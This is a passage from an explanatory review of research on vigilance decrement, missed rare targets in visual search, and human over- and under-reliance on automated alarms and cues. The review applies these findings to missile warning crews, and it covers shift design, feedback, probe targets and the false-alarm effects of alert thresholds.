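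In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) required people to judge every image in a stream as short or long, so that a failure to respond could not be mistaken for a judgement. As time passed, the criterion rose while sensitivity stayed level. People also failed to respond more often, but this didn't account for the rise in the criterion.

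Klein and Feltmate conclude from 75 years of research that rare false alarms or lapses of attention can make sensitivity appear to fall when it hasn't, but that ruling out a real loss in every situation goes too far. They want researchers to repeat Parasuraman's and See's sorting of tasks with better methods. That seems right, and the possibility of a real loss matters for missile warning, because an operator who compares fast-arriving events with a remembered picture of a missile plume is doing the kind of task most likely to reduce sensitivity. For most other watches, the best-supported account is that people become more reluctant to report faint signals and spend more time not paying attention at all. Reluctance mainly affects how people report ambiguous events, while a lapse of attention can make them miss even an obvious one.

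### Why watching gets worse

Researchers have proposed many explanations, most of them variations on four ideas.

| Explanation | What happens during the watch | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Constant effort uses up a limited mental capacity | Sensitivity falls, and hard tasks or lack of sleep make the decline worse |
| Boredom | Monotony leads people to do the task mindlessly | Dull, easy tasks produce a decline, and variety reduces it |
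| Mind wandering | Attention drifts to the watcher's own thoughts | Lapses and off-task thoughts increase together |
| Expectancy | The watcher learns how rare signals are | The criterion rises, most of all in people who expected frequent signals |

Some evidence supports depletion. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which harder tasks produced larger declines, and others in which lack of sleep made the declines worse. The National Academies also describe a three-hour watch that raised people's levels of adrenaline and noradrenaline, and a 40-minute watch after which people rated their fatigue 120 per cent higher. The hormone levels and fatigue ratings show that watching is a strain, but not that the strain uses up the ability to detect signals. If depletion were the main cause, sensitivity should fall, but most recent experiments that tested for such a fall did not find one.

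Other experiments lend some support to explanations based on boredom and mind wandering. In some, people did worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once, and in others they improved when the task became more varied. People also report more off-task thoughts as a watch continues. One study found that performance declined markedly at low and high mental load but not in between. This would reconcile boredom with depletion, but the result doesn't always replicate. Under the resource-control account, lapses occur because people gradually lose control over where they direct their attention, although their capacity for it stays constant.

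Expectancy is the most direct explanation for a rising criterion. People often begin an experiment by reporting more signals than actually occur, then reduce their reports towards the true rate. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies, which found that this adjustment accounts for much of the change in criterion. Gawron (2019), in *The Watching*, describes how the adjustment could reinforce itself. A stricter watcher misses faint signals, concludes that signals are even rarer, and becomes stricter still.

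Training matters for the same reason. Instructors usually show trainees many signals in a short time, and Gawron reports that the performance of newly trained operators declines more than that of experienced ones. Training with fewer signals reduces the decline. But the National Academies cite several experiments in which people who had practised with frequent signals later detected more signals than people who had practised with rare ones. Practice with realistically rare signals may therefore reduce the decline partly because people detect fewer signals at the start of a watch, which wouldn't help a crew whose aim is to miss nothing.

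These explanations can all be partly true, and Klein and Feltmate expect that no single one will cover every case. The explanations also imply different remedies. Rest helps a watcher whose capacity is depleted, but it won't correct a mistaken idea of how common signals are.

### Symbols instead of faint flashes

Most of this research used flashes, tones and small differences in size. A missile warning operator mostly judges information that software has already processed, such as an object's trajectory and flight profile. Experiments with symbols are closer to that work, but their results have been much less consistent. In one, people watching pairs of digits detected fewer signals over time when the rule defining a signal was simple, but more when it was more complicated. Other researchers couldn't reproduce the increase.

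Gyles, Yamani and McCarley designed a cleaner test in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. They asked online participants to imagine they were cybersecurity officers. Every 1.5 seconds the screen showed four three-digit numbers that represented activity on four servers. Normal readings averaged 490 and malicious ones 510, but both varied so much that a single number was weak evidence. The best strategy was to estimate the average of all four, which could raise d′ from 1 for a single number to at most 2. One screen in five was malicious, and participants pressed a key when they thought they saw one.

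Over 12 minutes, the hit rate of the 180 people analysed fell by only about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from no change. According to a model of their responses, the share of screens they weren't paying attention to rose from 5 to 7 per cent, and the share of those screens they guessed were "malicious" fell from 70 to 56 per cent. But their estimates of the averages became more accurate, which partly offset the lapses, and their criterion didn't change.

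This is reassuring about reading numbers, but 12 minutes is short, and one signal in five is far from rare. In a longer test, the American aviation regulator, the FAA, had 48 men watch a simulated radar screen for two hours, with ten signals each half hour. Those with four or eight targets on the screen showed no decline. Those with sixteen took longer and longer to notice signals, mainly because more of their responses were very slow, as one would expect if their attention sometimes lapsed. The National Academies also describe complex displays with 6 to 36 places where a signal could appear. People watched these for several hours with little or no decline, but they missed many signals from the start.

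A detection rate that stays flat throughout a watch therefore doesn't prove that people are detecting events well. They can miss events because the events are rare, however long they have been watching, so experiments have to test the effect of rarity separately.

### Does it happen on real watches?

The researchers Robert Mackie and Peter Hancock both doubted that the decrement occurs on real watches. Hancock has called it "iatrogenic", a term for illness caused by a doctor, because he thinks experimenters produce it by imposing an artificial and pointless task. A laboratory volunteer loses nothing by missing a double jump, but a radar operator's miss could endanger comrades at sea.

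*Vigilance Latencies to Aircraft Detection Among NORAD Surveillance Operators* (Pigeau and colleagues, 1995) is the field study closest to missile warning. It measured how long operators at NORAD's centre in North Bay, Ontario, took to notice aircraft on their consoles. These operators had to identify every aircraft entering Canadian airspace. Their performance declined during real work, but less than in laboratory studies, and the midnight shift was especially prone to the decline. The study measured delays, which are less serious than misses but still matter in missile warning, where crews have about three minutes for their first judgement. Aircraft are far more common than missiles, so these operators rarely faced long stretches with nothing to find.

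In reply to Hancock, Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies of automated driving in which drivers detected critical events less well as time passed, and similar results from surveillance and military monitoring. They also cite an exception, in which people examining mammograms showed no loss of sensitivity over time. Much of the evidence for a decline comes from simulations. In one, soldiers stood in a foxhole position for three hours and fired at pop-up silhouettes. They became slower to detect targets and reported feeling less vigorous and more tired.

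Mackworth's airmen are also evidence against Hancock's view, because the Royal Air Force noticed their decline before any psychologist had set them a task. Overall, the field evidence supports a real effect that is smaller than in the laboratory and worse at night. None of it comes from a missile warning crew watching for an attack, so the laboratory curves are a poor guide to how many warnings such a crew would miss in its second hour.

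### Shifts, breaks and feedback

Most of the decline occurs in the first half hour, so cutting a shift from twelve hours to eight would do little to prevent it. The length of each uninterrupted watch matters more. OGHFA's *Attention and Vigilance*, a briefing note for aviation, reports that air traffic controllers detected aircraft faster when they alternated 20 minutes of work with 20 of rest than when both periods lasted 60 minutes, particularly at night. Based on the soldiers' results, the experimenters recommended sentry duty of an hour or less.

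Alternating equal periods of work and rest requires twice as many people, which is expensive for a crew that works round the clock. Breaks of 30 seconds every five minutes would cost less, but someone else has to watch during them, and the benefit found in the laboratory may not carry over to real shifts. Night crews need the most frequent relief, and sleep before a shift matters at least as much as breaks within it. In a simulated radar task, detections fell from 100 to 70 per cent as time awake rose from 6 to 66 hours.

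Quiet periods also impair detection after they end. The National Academies describe an experiment in which the pace of events suddenly rose during a watch. People who had started at the slow pace detected considerably fewer signals after the change than people who had worked at the fast pace all along. Missile crews face such changes because launches now come in bursts, so a supervisor has reason to bring in fresh operators when a barrage begins.

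Adding a second watcher doesn't reliably improve detection. Some experiments found that teams detected more signals than individuals, others found no advantage, and in at least one the teams did worse. In another, a companion improved a person's performance only if the companion could see how well that person was doing. That result favours an arrangement like Buckley's, in which a second operator checks the first one's judgement, over one in which two people watch the same screen.

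Feedback has stronger support. In the second experiment of *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, people did a repetitive 18-minute task with or without regular reports on their performance. Measured sensitivity fell in both groups, with an effect size of 1.09 without feedback and 0.40 with it. The feedback group also kept up its hit rate and became less reluctant to report signals than the other group did.

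Feedback requires someone to know the right answer, so missile warning crews can get it on ordinary launches but have never had it on a real attack. Supervisors could insert simulated attacks into a watch, which would remind operators what an attack looks like and allow feedback on their responses. Gawron compares introducing false signals to crying wolf and warns that they can mislead an operator about the system's state. A missile warning operator misled in this way might report an attack.

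## Laboratory experiments on rare targets

People miss rare targets even when they have just started looking. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had volunteers search artificial baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when 1 in 100 images did, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

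Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It is separate from the decline over a long watch, and in one way more surprising. A watcher could miss a double jump on Mackworth's clock by looking away for a moment, but in a search task, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the image stays on the screen until the searcher chooses to move on.

It makes sense to require stronger evidence before reporting a rare target. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best criterion β rises from 1 to 99 when prevalence falls from 50 to 1 per cent. This caution becomes a problem when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, because people seem to respond more to rarity than to the consequences of an error. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) rewarded people for finding targets of differing rarity. Extra reward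 for the rare ones helped, but prevalence had the stronger effect when the two conflicted.

### Why searchers miss rare targets

Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that when targets are rare, searchers demand more evidence before they call an item a target and give up sooner on an image in which they have found nothing.

When targets are rare, people look at fewer items before answering "absent", and they answer faster. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) cites an eye-tracking experiment in which 10 per cent of displays contained a target. In 76 per cent of the misses, the searcher never looked at the target, and in the rest, the searcher looked straight at it but failed to recognise it.

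The evidence for a stricter criterion comes from many more experiments. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 40 to 60 per cent of displays held a target with one in which 1 to 30 per cent did. On average, the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare, a very large difference, and sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift is probably smaller. The biggest shifts came from small studies, which suggests that some small studies with weak results were never published. More than half of the eligible comparisons also lacked usable data.

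A stricter measured criterion could still result from people ending their searches early. Researchers calculate the criterion from hits and false alarms, and someone who stops looking early will probably produce fewer of both. Lapses of attention caused a similar confusion in the vigilance experiments and may matter here too.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had people search 1,420 displays online for a T among Ls. The T appeared in 10 per cent of displays for 27 of the people analysed and in 50 per cent for the other 33. After one in four displays, participants said whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. They made more errors when their minds had wandered. On displays with a target, the rare-target group reported more mind wandering than the other group. In most of the team's comparisons,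 adding prevalence to a statistical model that already included mind wandering did little to improve its predictions of errors.

Taken literally, this would mean that rarity has no effect of its own. Dewis and colleagues thought that was too extreme, given two decades of contrary findings. They concluded that mind wandering explains much, but not all, of the effect. They also suspect that their questions kept drawing people's attention back to the task, which would mean the study underestimates the role of mind wandering.

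It may instead overestimate that role. On displays without a target, which made up 90 per cent of the rare-target group's work, mind wandering did not clearly differ between the groups. People who have just found a target may also be more likely to say they were concentrating, so the hit could explain the answer rather than concentration explaining the hit. The models also included a separate baseline accuracy for each person, and because each person saw only one prevalence, those baselines could absorb a direct effect of rarity. Mind wandering probably contributes, but this experiment can't establish how much.

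### Moving displays

Nearly all of these experiments used still images, but missile warning crews watch a continuous feed. Becker and colleagues, who included researchers from the U.S. Navy's submarine medical laboratory, tested a task closer to watching radar or sonar. For 24 minutes, participants watched letters drift across a screen, 24 at a time, each taking about six seconds to cross. They pressed a key when they saw the target letter, which was present in either 10 or 40 per cent of the six-second periods. They had no key for reporting that the target was absent, so they could not end a search early. Another group searched still displays of the same letters.

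Across both kinds of display, people found 48 per cent of the more common targets and 44 per cent of the rare ones. The drop was about the same whether or not the letters moved, but it was so small that the experiment could easily have missed a difference between the two displays. Movement made the task harder in general, and people found only 37 per cent of the rare moving targets. Most of the moving targets they found were near the middle of the screen, perhaps because they rested their eyes there and waited for letters to pass.

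Becker and colleagues suggest that people form a rough first impression of every item and look closely only at those that seem promising enough. They propose that when targets are rare, an item has to look more promising to get a closer look. This could explain misses in a display that never ends, where early quitting can't be the cause.

In a second experiment, each person searched for two letters, one present in 40 per cent of periods and the other in 10 per cent. Half of all periods held a target, yet people still found only 37 per cent of the rare letters, compared with 41 per cent of the common ones. Detection seems to depend on how often each kind of target appears, as well as how often any target appears. If this result carries over to missile warning, a crew's daily practice with ordinary launches won't protect it from missing a nuclear attack.

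### Professionals, and targets rarer than one in a hundred

Training doesn't remove the effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals (radiologists and airport screeners). The best evidence from real work comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3 to 1 per cent, and no radiologist reported noticing an inserted case. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, at 50 per cent prevalence, and missed 12 per cent of the cancers.

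False alarms were somewhat higher in the laboratory, at 27 per cent compared with 20 per cent in the clinic, but that difference could be chance. Besides the difference in prevalence, the radiologists knew that the laboratory cases were a test. That would more likely make them careless in the laboratory than in the clinic, where they believed patients were waiting for an answer. The study is small, but its results are hard to explain without a real effect of rarity, and they suggest that high stakes don't cancel that effect.

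Few experiments have used targets that appear in less than 1 per cent of images, because each volunteer would have to search thousands of empty images to see a handful of them. A mobile game about airport screening avoided this problem by having a huge number of players. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Players also had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap.

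Even 0.15 per cent is 1,500 times the rate of one attack per million events in the earlier example, and 1 per cent is 10,000 times that rate. Extending the game's trend downwards would bring detections to zero long before one in a million, so the trend should not be extrapolated that far. Laboratory volunteers also know that a target will appear eventually, whereas a missile warning officer can reasonably expect to retire without seeing a real attack.

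This limits how far the experiments apply to pre-screening. A filter raises the prevalence that the reviewer sees, so the low-prevalence effect gives good reason to expect the reviewer to catch more of the real events. In the earlier example of a filter and a reviewer, prevalence rose from 0.1 to 8.7 per cent, which is within the range that researchers have tested. But if a filter raises the chance that an alert is a real nuclear attack from one in a million to one in 10,000, prevalence is still far below that range.

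### Feedback and motivation

Many attempts to reduce the effect have failed. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes one, in which searchers were shown which parts of the image they had not yet looked at. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list others, including forced delays before answering and splitting each display into two halves. Having two people search helped in some experiments but not in others. The effect did disappear when people were told to pick whichever item looked most like the target. But this instruction produces a suspect on every display, and the effect came back when other researchers added a second question asking whether the suspect really was a target.

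Feedback reduced the decline in long watches, but it can be harmful in searches for rare targets. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the shift towards a stricter criterion was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every display whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn how rare targets are. Some experiments without feedback found no shift. In tasks where people sort single items into categories, the criterion can even loosen, so that they accept items they would once have rejected. Missile warning crews soon learn that each launch they track was not an attack on the homeland, which resembles the feedback that makes people stricter.

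Changing the mix of cases on which people get feedback can reverse the shift. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 290 people who label medical images for small cash prizes. They looked for cancerous white blood cells, which made up 20 per cent of the images that needed labels. A third of the images they saw were test items with known answers, and they got feedback only on these. When 20 per cent of the test items were also cancerous, individual labellers missed roughly 35 to 40 per cent of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10 to 15 per cent of the others. When half the test items were cancerous, misses fell and false alarms rose, which brought the two rates much closer.

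Epping and colleagues also show why adding more people may not help. In an earlier experiment, students who knew that 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous missed 51 per cent of the cancerous ones, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each of three people has a 40 per cent chance of spotting a target, a majority of them will spot it only 35 per cent of the time. Letting any one person raise the alarm would avoid this but cause more false alarms.

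Asking labellers for a probability instead of a yes or no worked better. The team used the test items to correct the labellers' tendency to guess too low, first for each person and then for the group. When cancerous cells made up 20 per cent of the test items, groups of nine missed about 9 per cent of cancerous cells after this correction and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the others, while groups giving yes-or-no answers missed 28 per cent. The correction needs a stock of real targets with known answers, which nobody has for nuclear attacks.

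Kunar and colleagues tried misleading feedback and appeals to motivation on volunteers with no medical training. Most of the volunteers searched 500 mammograms, 4 per cent of which contained a cancer, but one experiment used letters instead. Each group had 20 people. The table gives the changes, in standard deviations, compared with a group that got no such treatment.

| Treatment | Task | Misses | False alarms |
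|---|---|---|---|
| Told, falsely, that they missed about twice as many cancers as most people | Mammograms | Down 1.63 | Up 1.29 |
| Told, falsely, that they missed fewer than most people | Mammograms | No clear change | No clear change |
| Told, falsely, that they made too many errors of both kinds | Mammograms | No clear change | Up 1.03 |
| Signed a pledge to do their best | Letters | Down 0.79 | No clear change |
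| Signed the same pledge | Mammograms | No clear change | No clear change |
| Read a passage on how the research could save lives | Mammograms | Down 0.87 | No clear change |

Telling people that they missed too many cancers made them more willing to report one but no better at recognising one. When they were also told that they raised too many false alarms, they raised more of them and caught no more cancers. This suggests that such feedback may work poorly in missile warning, where supervisors have to warn crews against both errors.

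The passage on saving lives appears to have reduced misses without raising false alarms, but with groups of 20 a modest rise could have gone unnoticed. It also worked on volunteers who had nothing at stake beyond pay or course credit. Kunar and colleagues suspect that the pledge failed with mammograms because the subject already made people try hard. Missile warning crews presumably try hard already, so reminding them that the job matters may help little.

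### Inserting extra targets

The remaining approach is to make targets less rare. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the effect. The only one that raised detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts of images in which targets were common, with feedback, into a long run in which they were rare. Peltier and Becker note in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) that the bursts also raised false alarms.

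Becker and colleagues' 2026 experiments on probe trials compared such bursts with single test targets scattered through the task, like the fake weapons that airports already insert into X-ray images. In the first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10 per cent of which held a target. Adding either a burst of 50 displays or 50 scattered targets, with feedback, improved detection of the real targets by a similar amount. False alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent throughout, too few for the team to calculate the criterion in the usual way. Searchers rarely mistake an L for a T once they look at it, so a task with more ambiguous targets, such as baggage screening, might well show the rise in false alarms that Wolfe's bursts produced.

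Later experiments used two targets, a T and an O, and varied which one the test trials contained. The benefit grew with the number of matching tests:

| Share of test targets that matched | Gain in detection, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| None | No gain |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

Eye-tracking of 32 people helped explain why test targets improve detection. With test targets, hits rose from 68 to 76 per cent. People looked first at items resembling the target that appeared most often in the tests, and so overlooked fewer targets altogether. They didn't search more items before giving up. In a further experiment with 81 people, test targets still helped without feedback, although only for the letter that appeared often. They therefore seem to help mainly by leading people to expect that kind of target.

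*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, found that inserting known targets gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen every image. A second screener doubles the cost of the work, so inserting known targets could still be worthwhile where that is too expensive.

For missile warning, the first difficulty is the number of tests. The first probe experiment added one test target for every five real displays. At that rate, a crew that sees between six and twenty missiles in a shift would also see one to four simulated attacks, and someone would have to identify each as a simulation before the report went any further. The second difficulty is that the tests have to resemble a real attack. Supervisors who always simulated a massed launch from Russian silos would train crews to expect one, and these results suggest that such training would do little to help them notice a single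 missile from a submarine.

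## Experiments on watching with a machine's help

People's attention drifts during a long watch, and after many empty images they give up sooner on the next one. Software has neither problem, so it can take over this part of watching, which people do worst. The reviewer then judges the machine's reports rather than searching for events, and has to decide whether to believe each alarm and whether to keep looking when there is none.

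Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two kinds of trust in a machine. *Compliance* is acting on its alarms, and *reliance* is holding back while it is silent. People can do too much or too little of either. *Automation complacency* means checking a machine's work less because it is usually right. *Automation bias* means following its wrong advice or overlooking what it didn't flag. In the *cry-wolf effect*, the opposite failing, people respond to alarms more slowly or less often after many false ones.

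In nearly all the experiments on these failings, people could still see the raw data behind the machine's reports. The results therefore show how well people catch a machine's misses when they can look at the data themselves, which a reviewer who sees only what the machine passes on can't do.

### When the machine is usually right

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed high or stayed low for some people, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

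After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures. When people had only to monitor the routine, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability was constant. Complacency therefore seems to depend on having other work to do and a machine steady enough to leave unchecked. It looks more like a choice about where to direct attention, which people may not notice they are making, than like the fading of attention on Mackworth's clock.

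When an automated routine misses malfunctions repeatedly, people get some reminder to check it. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) removed that reminder by having the automation fail only once. Among people who also had to steer and manage fuel, more noticed the failure when it came in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. People who only monitored the same display detected it equally well early and late. This is one of the few designs that resemble missile warning in the most important respect, since a crew might meet only one serious software failure in a career. However, the participants had watched the automation work for at most half an hour, while a crew may have watched it work for years.

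In a two-hour simulation, 131 students relied on a machine less as they tired. Each student supervised four drones. In the harder of two surveillance tasks, software marked the tanks it classified as enemies, and the student had 20 seconds to accept or reject its recommendation. The recommendations were right 87 per cent of the time for about half the students and 60 per cent for the rest. Among students with the less accurate software, accuracy held up for 45 minutes, declined over the next hour, and recovered in the last 15 minutes, when they could see on the map that the mission was nearly over.

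At first the students agreed with the software more often than its accuracy justified, but their agreement fell over the two hours, and by the end they agreed less often than it justified. Perhaps they ignored the software's advice to save the effort of judging it. A supervisor who worries only about complacency could overlook the risk that a tired reviewer stops using good advice. The students also left more images unopened after the first 45 minutes.

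One remedy is to give the task back to the operator from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that changing who did the task during a session improved people's monitoring of the automation, whether the changes were based on a model of the operator or on the operator's actual performance. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. For a missile crew, giving the task back would mean having operators pick launches out of the sensor data themselves for part of a shift, while the software runs in the background in case they miss one.

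### When most alarms are false

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, tested how a detector's positive predictive value (the share of its warnings that are real) affects how fast people respond. Participants kept up a tracking task while the detector issued warnings, and earned bonuses or paid penalties based on their tracking accuracy and response speed. They responded quickly when most warnings were real, and mostly late when few were. In between, response times fell into a fast cluster and a slow one, as if people either left the tracking task at once or first finished what they were doing.

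These strategies were close to the best possible for the payoffs. Dropping another task to answer an alarm makes sense when

positive predictive value × harm from answering a real alarm late > cost of the interruption

If answering a real alarm late does 20 times as much harm as an interruption, an immediate response is worthwhile only when more than 5 per cent of alarms are real. If only one alarm in 10,000 is real, a late answer would have to do more than 10,000 times as much harm to justify an immediate response. Nuclear warning probably meets that condition, since the first check takes a crew a few minutes at most. But crews have been interrupted many times and have never answered a real attack late, so experience may lead them to weigh the two harms differently from their commanders.

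People don't always come so close to the best strategy. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), the experiment that first suggested separating compliance from reliance, people did not make the best use of a warning system, whether or not its warnings were valid.

In principle, false alarms should reduce only one kind of trust, compliance, and misses should reduce only the other, reliance. A household whose smoke alarm often sounds for toast but never misses a fire has reason to doubt the alarm when it sounds, but no reason to check for smoke when it is silent.

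Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in half of the 80 half-minute trials, and the student had to report each failure. One group had no help, and the others had an aid that gave a spoken alert when it detected a failure. Two of the aids were right in only 60 per cent of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect. The table shows what each aid did and how well people performed with it.

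| Aid | Real failures announced | False alarms | Failures missed by the aid | Person's d′ with the aid | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |

People whose aid gave false alarms did worse on the gauge than people with no aid. They were slow to answer even true alarms, probably because they checked the gauge first, and they still accepted 35 per cent of the false ones. People whose aid missed failures largely did the job themselves, and they overlooked only 5 per cent of the failures it missed. When that aid did give an alarm, they trusted it completely and answered as fast as people with the perfect aid.

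False alarms also made people trust the aid less when it was silent. The group that had them tracked the moving target badly even before any alert had sounded, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge although the aid never missed a failure. Earlier drone simulations had hinted at this. Dixon and Wickens, in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, found a trend in this direction that was too weak to be sure of. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, used eye tracking and found that people's attention moved to the raw data when the aid gave many false alarms. *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning* confirmed that the two kinds of error have different effects. Misses did not change how people responded to alerts, whereas false alarms changed both their responses to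 alerts and their behaviour when there was no alert. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice every false alarm but can overlook a miss, so false alarms do more to convince them that the machine is simply bad.

Another experiment from the same laboratory points toward a looser criterion, although the result above seems to favor a strict one. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots steer while a display warned them of approaching aircraft. When the designers lowered the alert's threshold, so that it gave four false alarms for every miss instead of one, the pilots complied less but judged conflicts more accurately and steered better.

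The two results may differ because the second aid gave false alarms less often. It sounded for about half of the harmless aircraft, and 72 per cent of its alarms were real. The aid in the gauge experiment sounded in four out of five harmless trials, and 56 per cent of its alarms were real. The pilots also had more to gain by waiting, because a conflict becomes easier to judge as the aircraft gets closer. A missile's track also becomes clearer with time, but the crew can wait only about three minutes.

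Real events were common in all of these experiments. Alarms for a nuclear attack have predictive values far below 56 per cent, yet crews don't ignore them altogether, so the effect doesn't simply grow as the value falls. Crews may still respond because the alert tone at Buckley also sounds for real missiles several times a shift. The tone therefore stays credible, but crews have reason to doubt the much rarer report that a missile is heading for North America.

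### Marks on images

Hospitals have long used software that marks suspicious spots on a scan. Kunar, who also ran the experiments on misleading feedback, has tested such marks in a series of similar mammogram searches. Patterson and Kunar (2024) summarise the results in *The message matters*. People miss fewer cancers when the software marks them. If the software marks nothing, or marks the wrong place, people miss more cancers than they would without it, and wrong marks also produce more false alarms. Telling people that the software is fallible weakens the effect. Telling them to ignore the marks also weakens it but doesn't remove it.

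Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, looked for the cause of the extra misses. They showed 163 people 300 displays of twelve faint letters on a background textured like breast tissue. A third of the displays contained a T among the Ls. One group searched without help. The other two groups saw a red circle in every display with a T and in half of the displays without one. When there was a T, the circle was round it 75 per cent of the time for one group and 25 per cent for the other, and otherwise round another letter. The table gives the share of Ts that people found.

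| | No circles | Circle right 75% of the time | Circle right 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All displays with a T | 63% | 78% | 67% |
| Circle round the T | – | 89% | 84% |
| Circle round another letter | – | 42% | 62% |

The more reliable circles helped overall, but when they were wrong, people found only two-thirds as many targets as people with no help. They gave up too soon. On displays that had a circle but no T, they answered after 3.3 seconds, while people with no help took 4.4 seconds. They also stopped earlier on displays without a circle. The less reliable circles did not have this effect. People still looked at the circled letter first, but if it was an L, they searched the rest as thoroughly as people with no help.

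Giving up early made some sense. Once someone had found that the circled letter was an L, the chance of a T elsewhere was 20 per cent in the group with reliable circles and 43 per cent in the group with unreliable ones. For someone starting on a display with no help, it was 33 per cent. People seem to have learned these odds roughly, without feedback during the main task, and to have searched accordingly.

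That adjustment becomes dangerous if the machine gets worse without anyone noticing. Suppose the reliable circles suddenly became right only 25 per cent of the time, while people went on searching as before. They would find about 54 per cent of the Ts, fewer than the 63 per cent that people found alone. In a laboratory they would soon notice the change. Missile warning software could become less reliable in the same way if an enemy used a weapon or flight path that the software's designers had not foreseen, and the crew would have no series of earlier failures to learn from.

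Patterson and Kunar wondered whether the marks were the cause, since a bright circle draws the eye and covers part of the image. They replaced the circle with a written message beside the mammogram. In four experiments, 152 students each searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. The software flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 normal images. The message on a flagged image was "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Likely". The other images carried either no message or one stating that cancer was absent or not likely.

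Students relied too much on the software even without a mark. Across the four experiments, they missed more cancers when the software hadn't flagged them and raised more false alarms on images it had flagged. The gap in misses was wider when every image carried a message. Students missed the fewest cancers overall when the software displayed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the rest, and false alarms were about the same in every version. An explicit all-clear therefore seems to do more harm than no message. In the "Cancer Likely" version without all-clears, though, students missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, which Patterson and Kunar couldn't explain.

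Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, call the over-reliance often blamed for bad computer-aided decisions "apparent", and the same caution applies to these experiments. A flagged image had a 1 in 5.5 chance of containing a cancer, and an unflagged one a 1 in 19 chance. By the formula for the best criterion, a rational reviewer would demand four times as much evidence on an unflagged image and so would miss more cancers there. Much of the students' behaviour fitted this pattern. Their criterion shifted a great deal with the software's message, while their sensitivity showed no reliable overall change. No group searched without the software, so nobody can tell how much of the shift was excessive.

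A strict filter would have removed 190 of the 300 images, including 10 of the 30 cancers. Prevalence in the remaining images would have risen from 10 to 18 per cent, but even a fully alert reviewer would have missed at least a third of the cancers. Students who relied too much on the machine did not have to miss that many.

The effect also appears when targets are very rare, at least by laboratory standards. Moher and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Russell and Kunar in which targets appeared in only 2 per cent of displays, and the cues affected people much as they did when targets were common.

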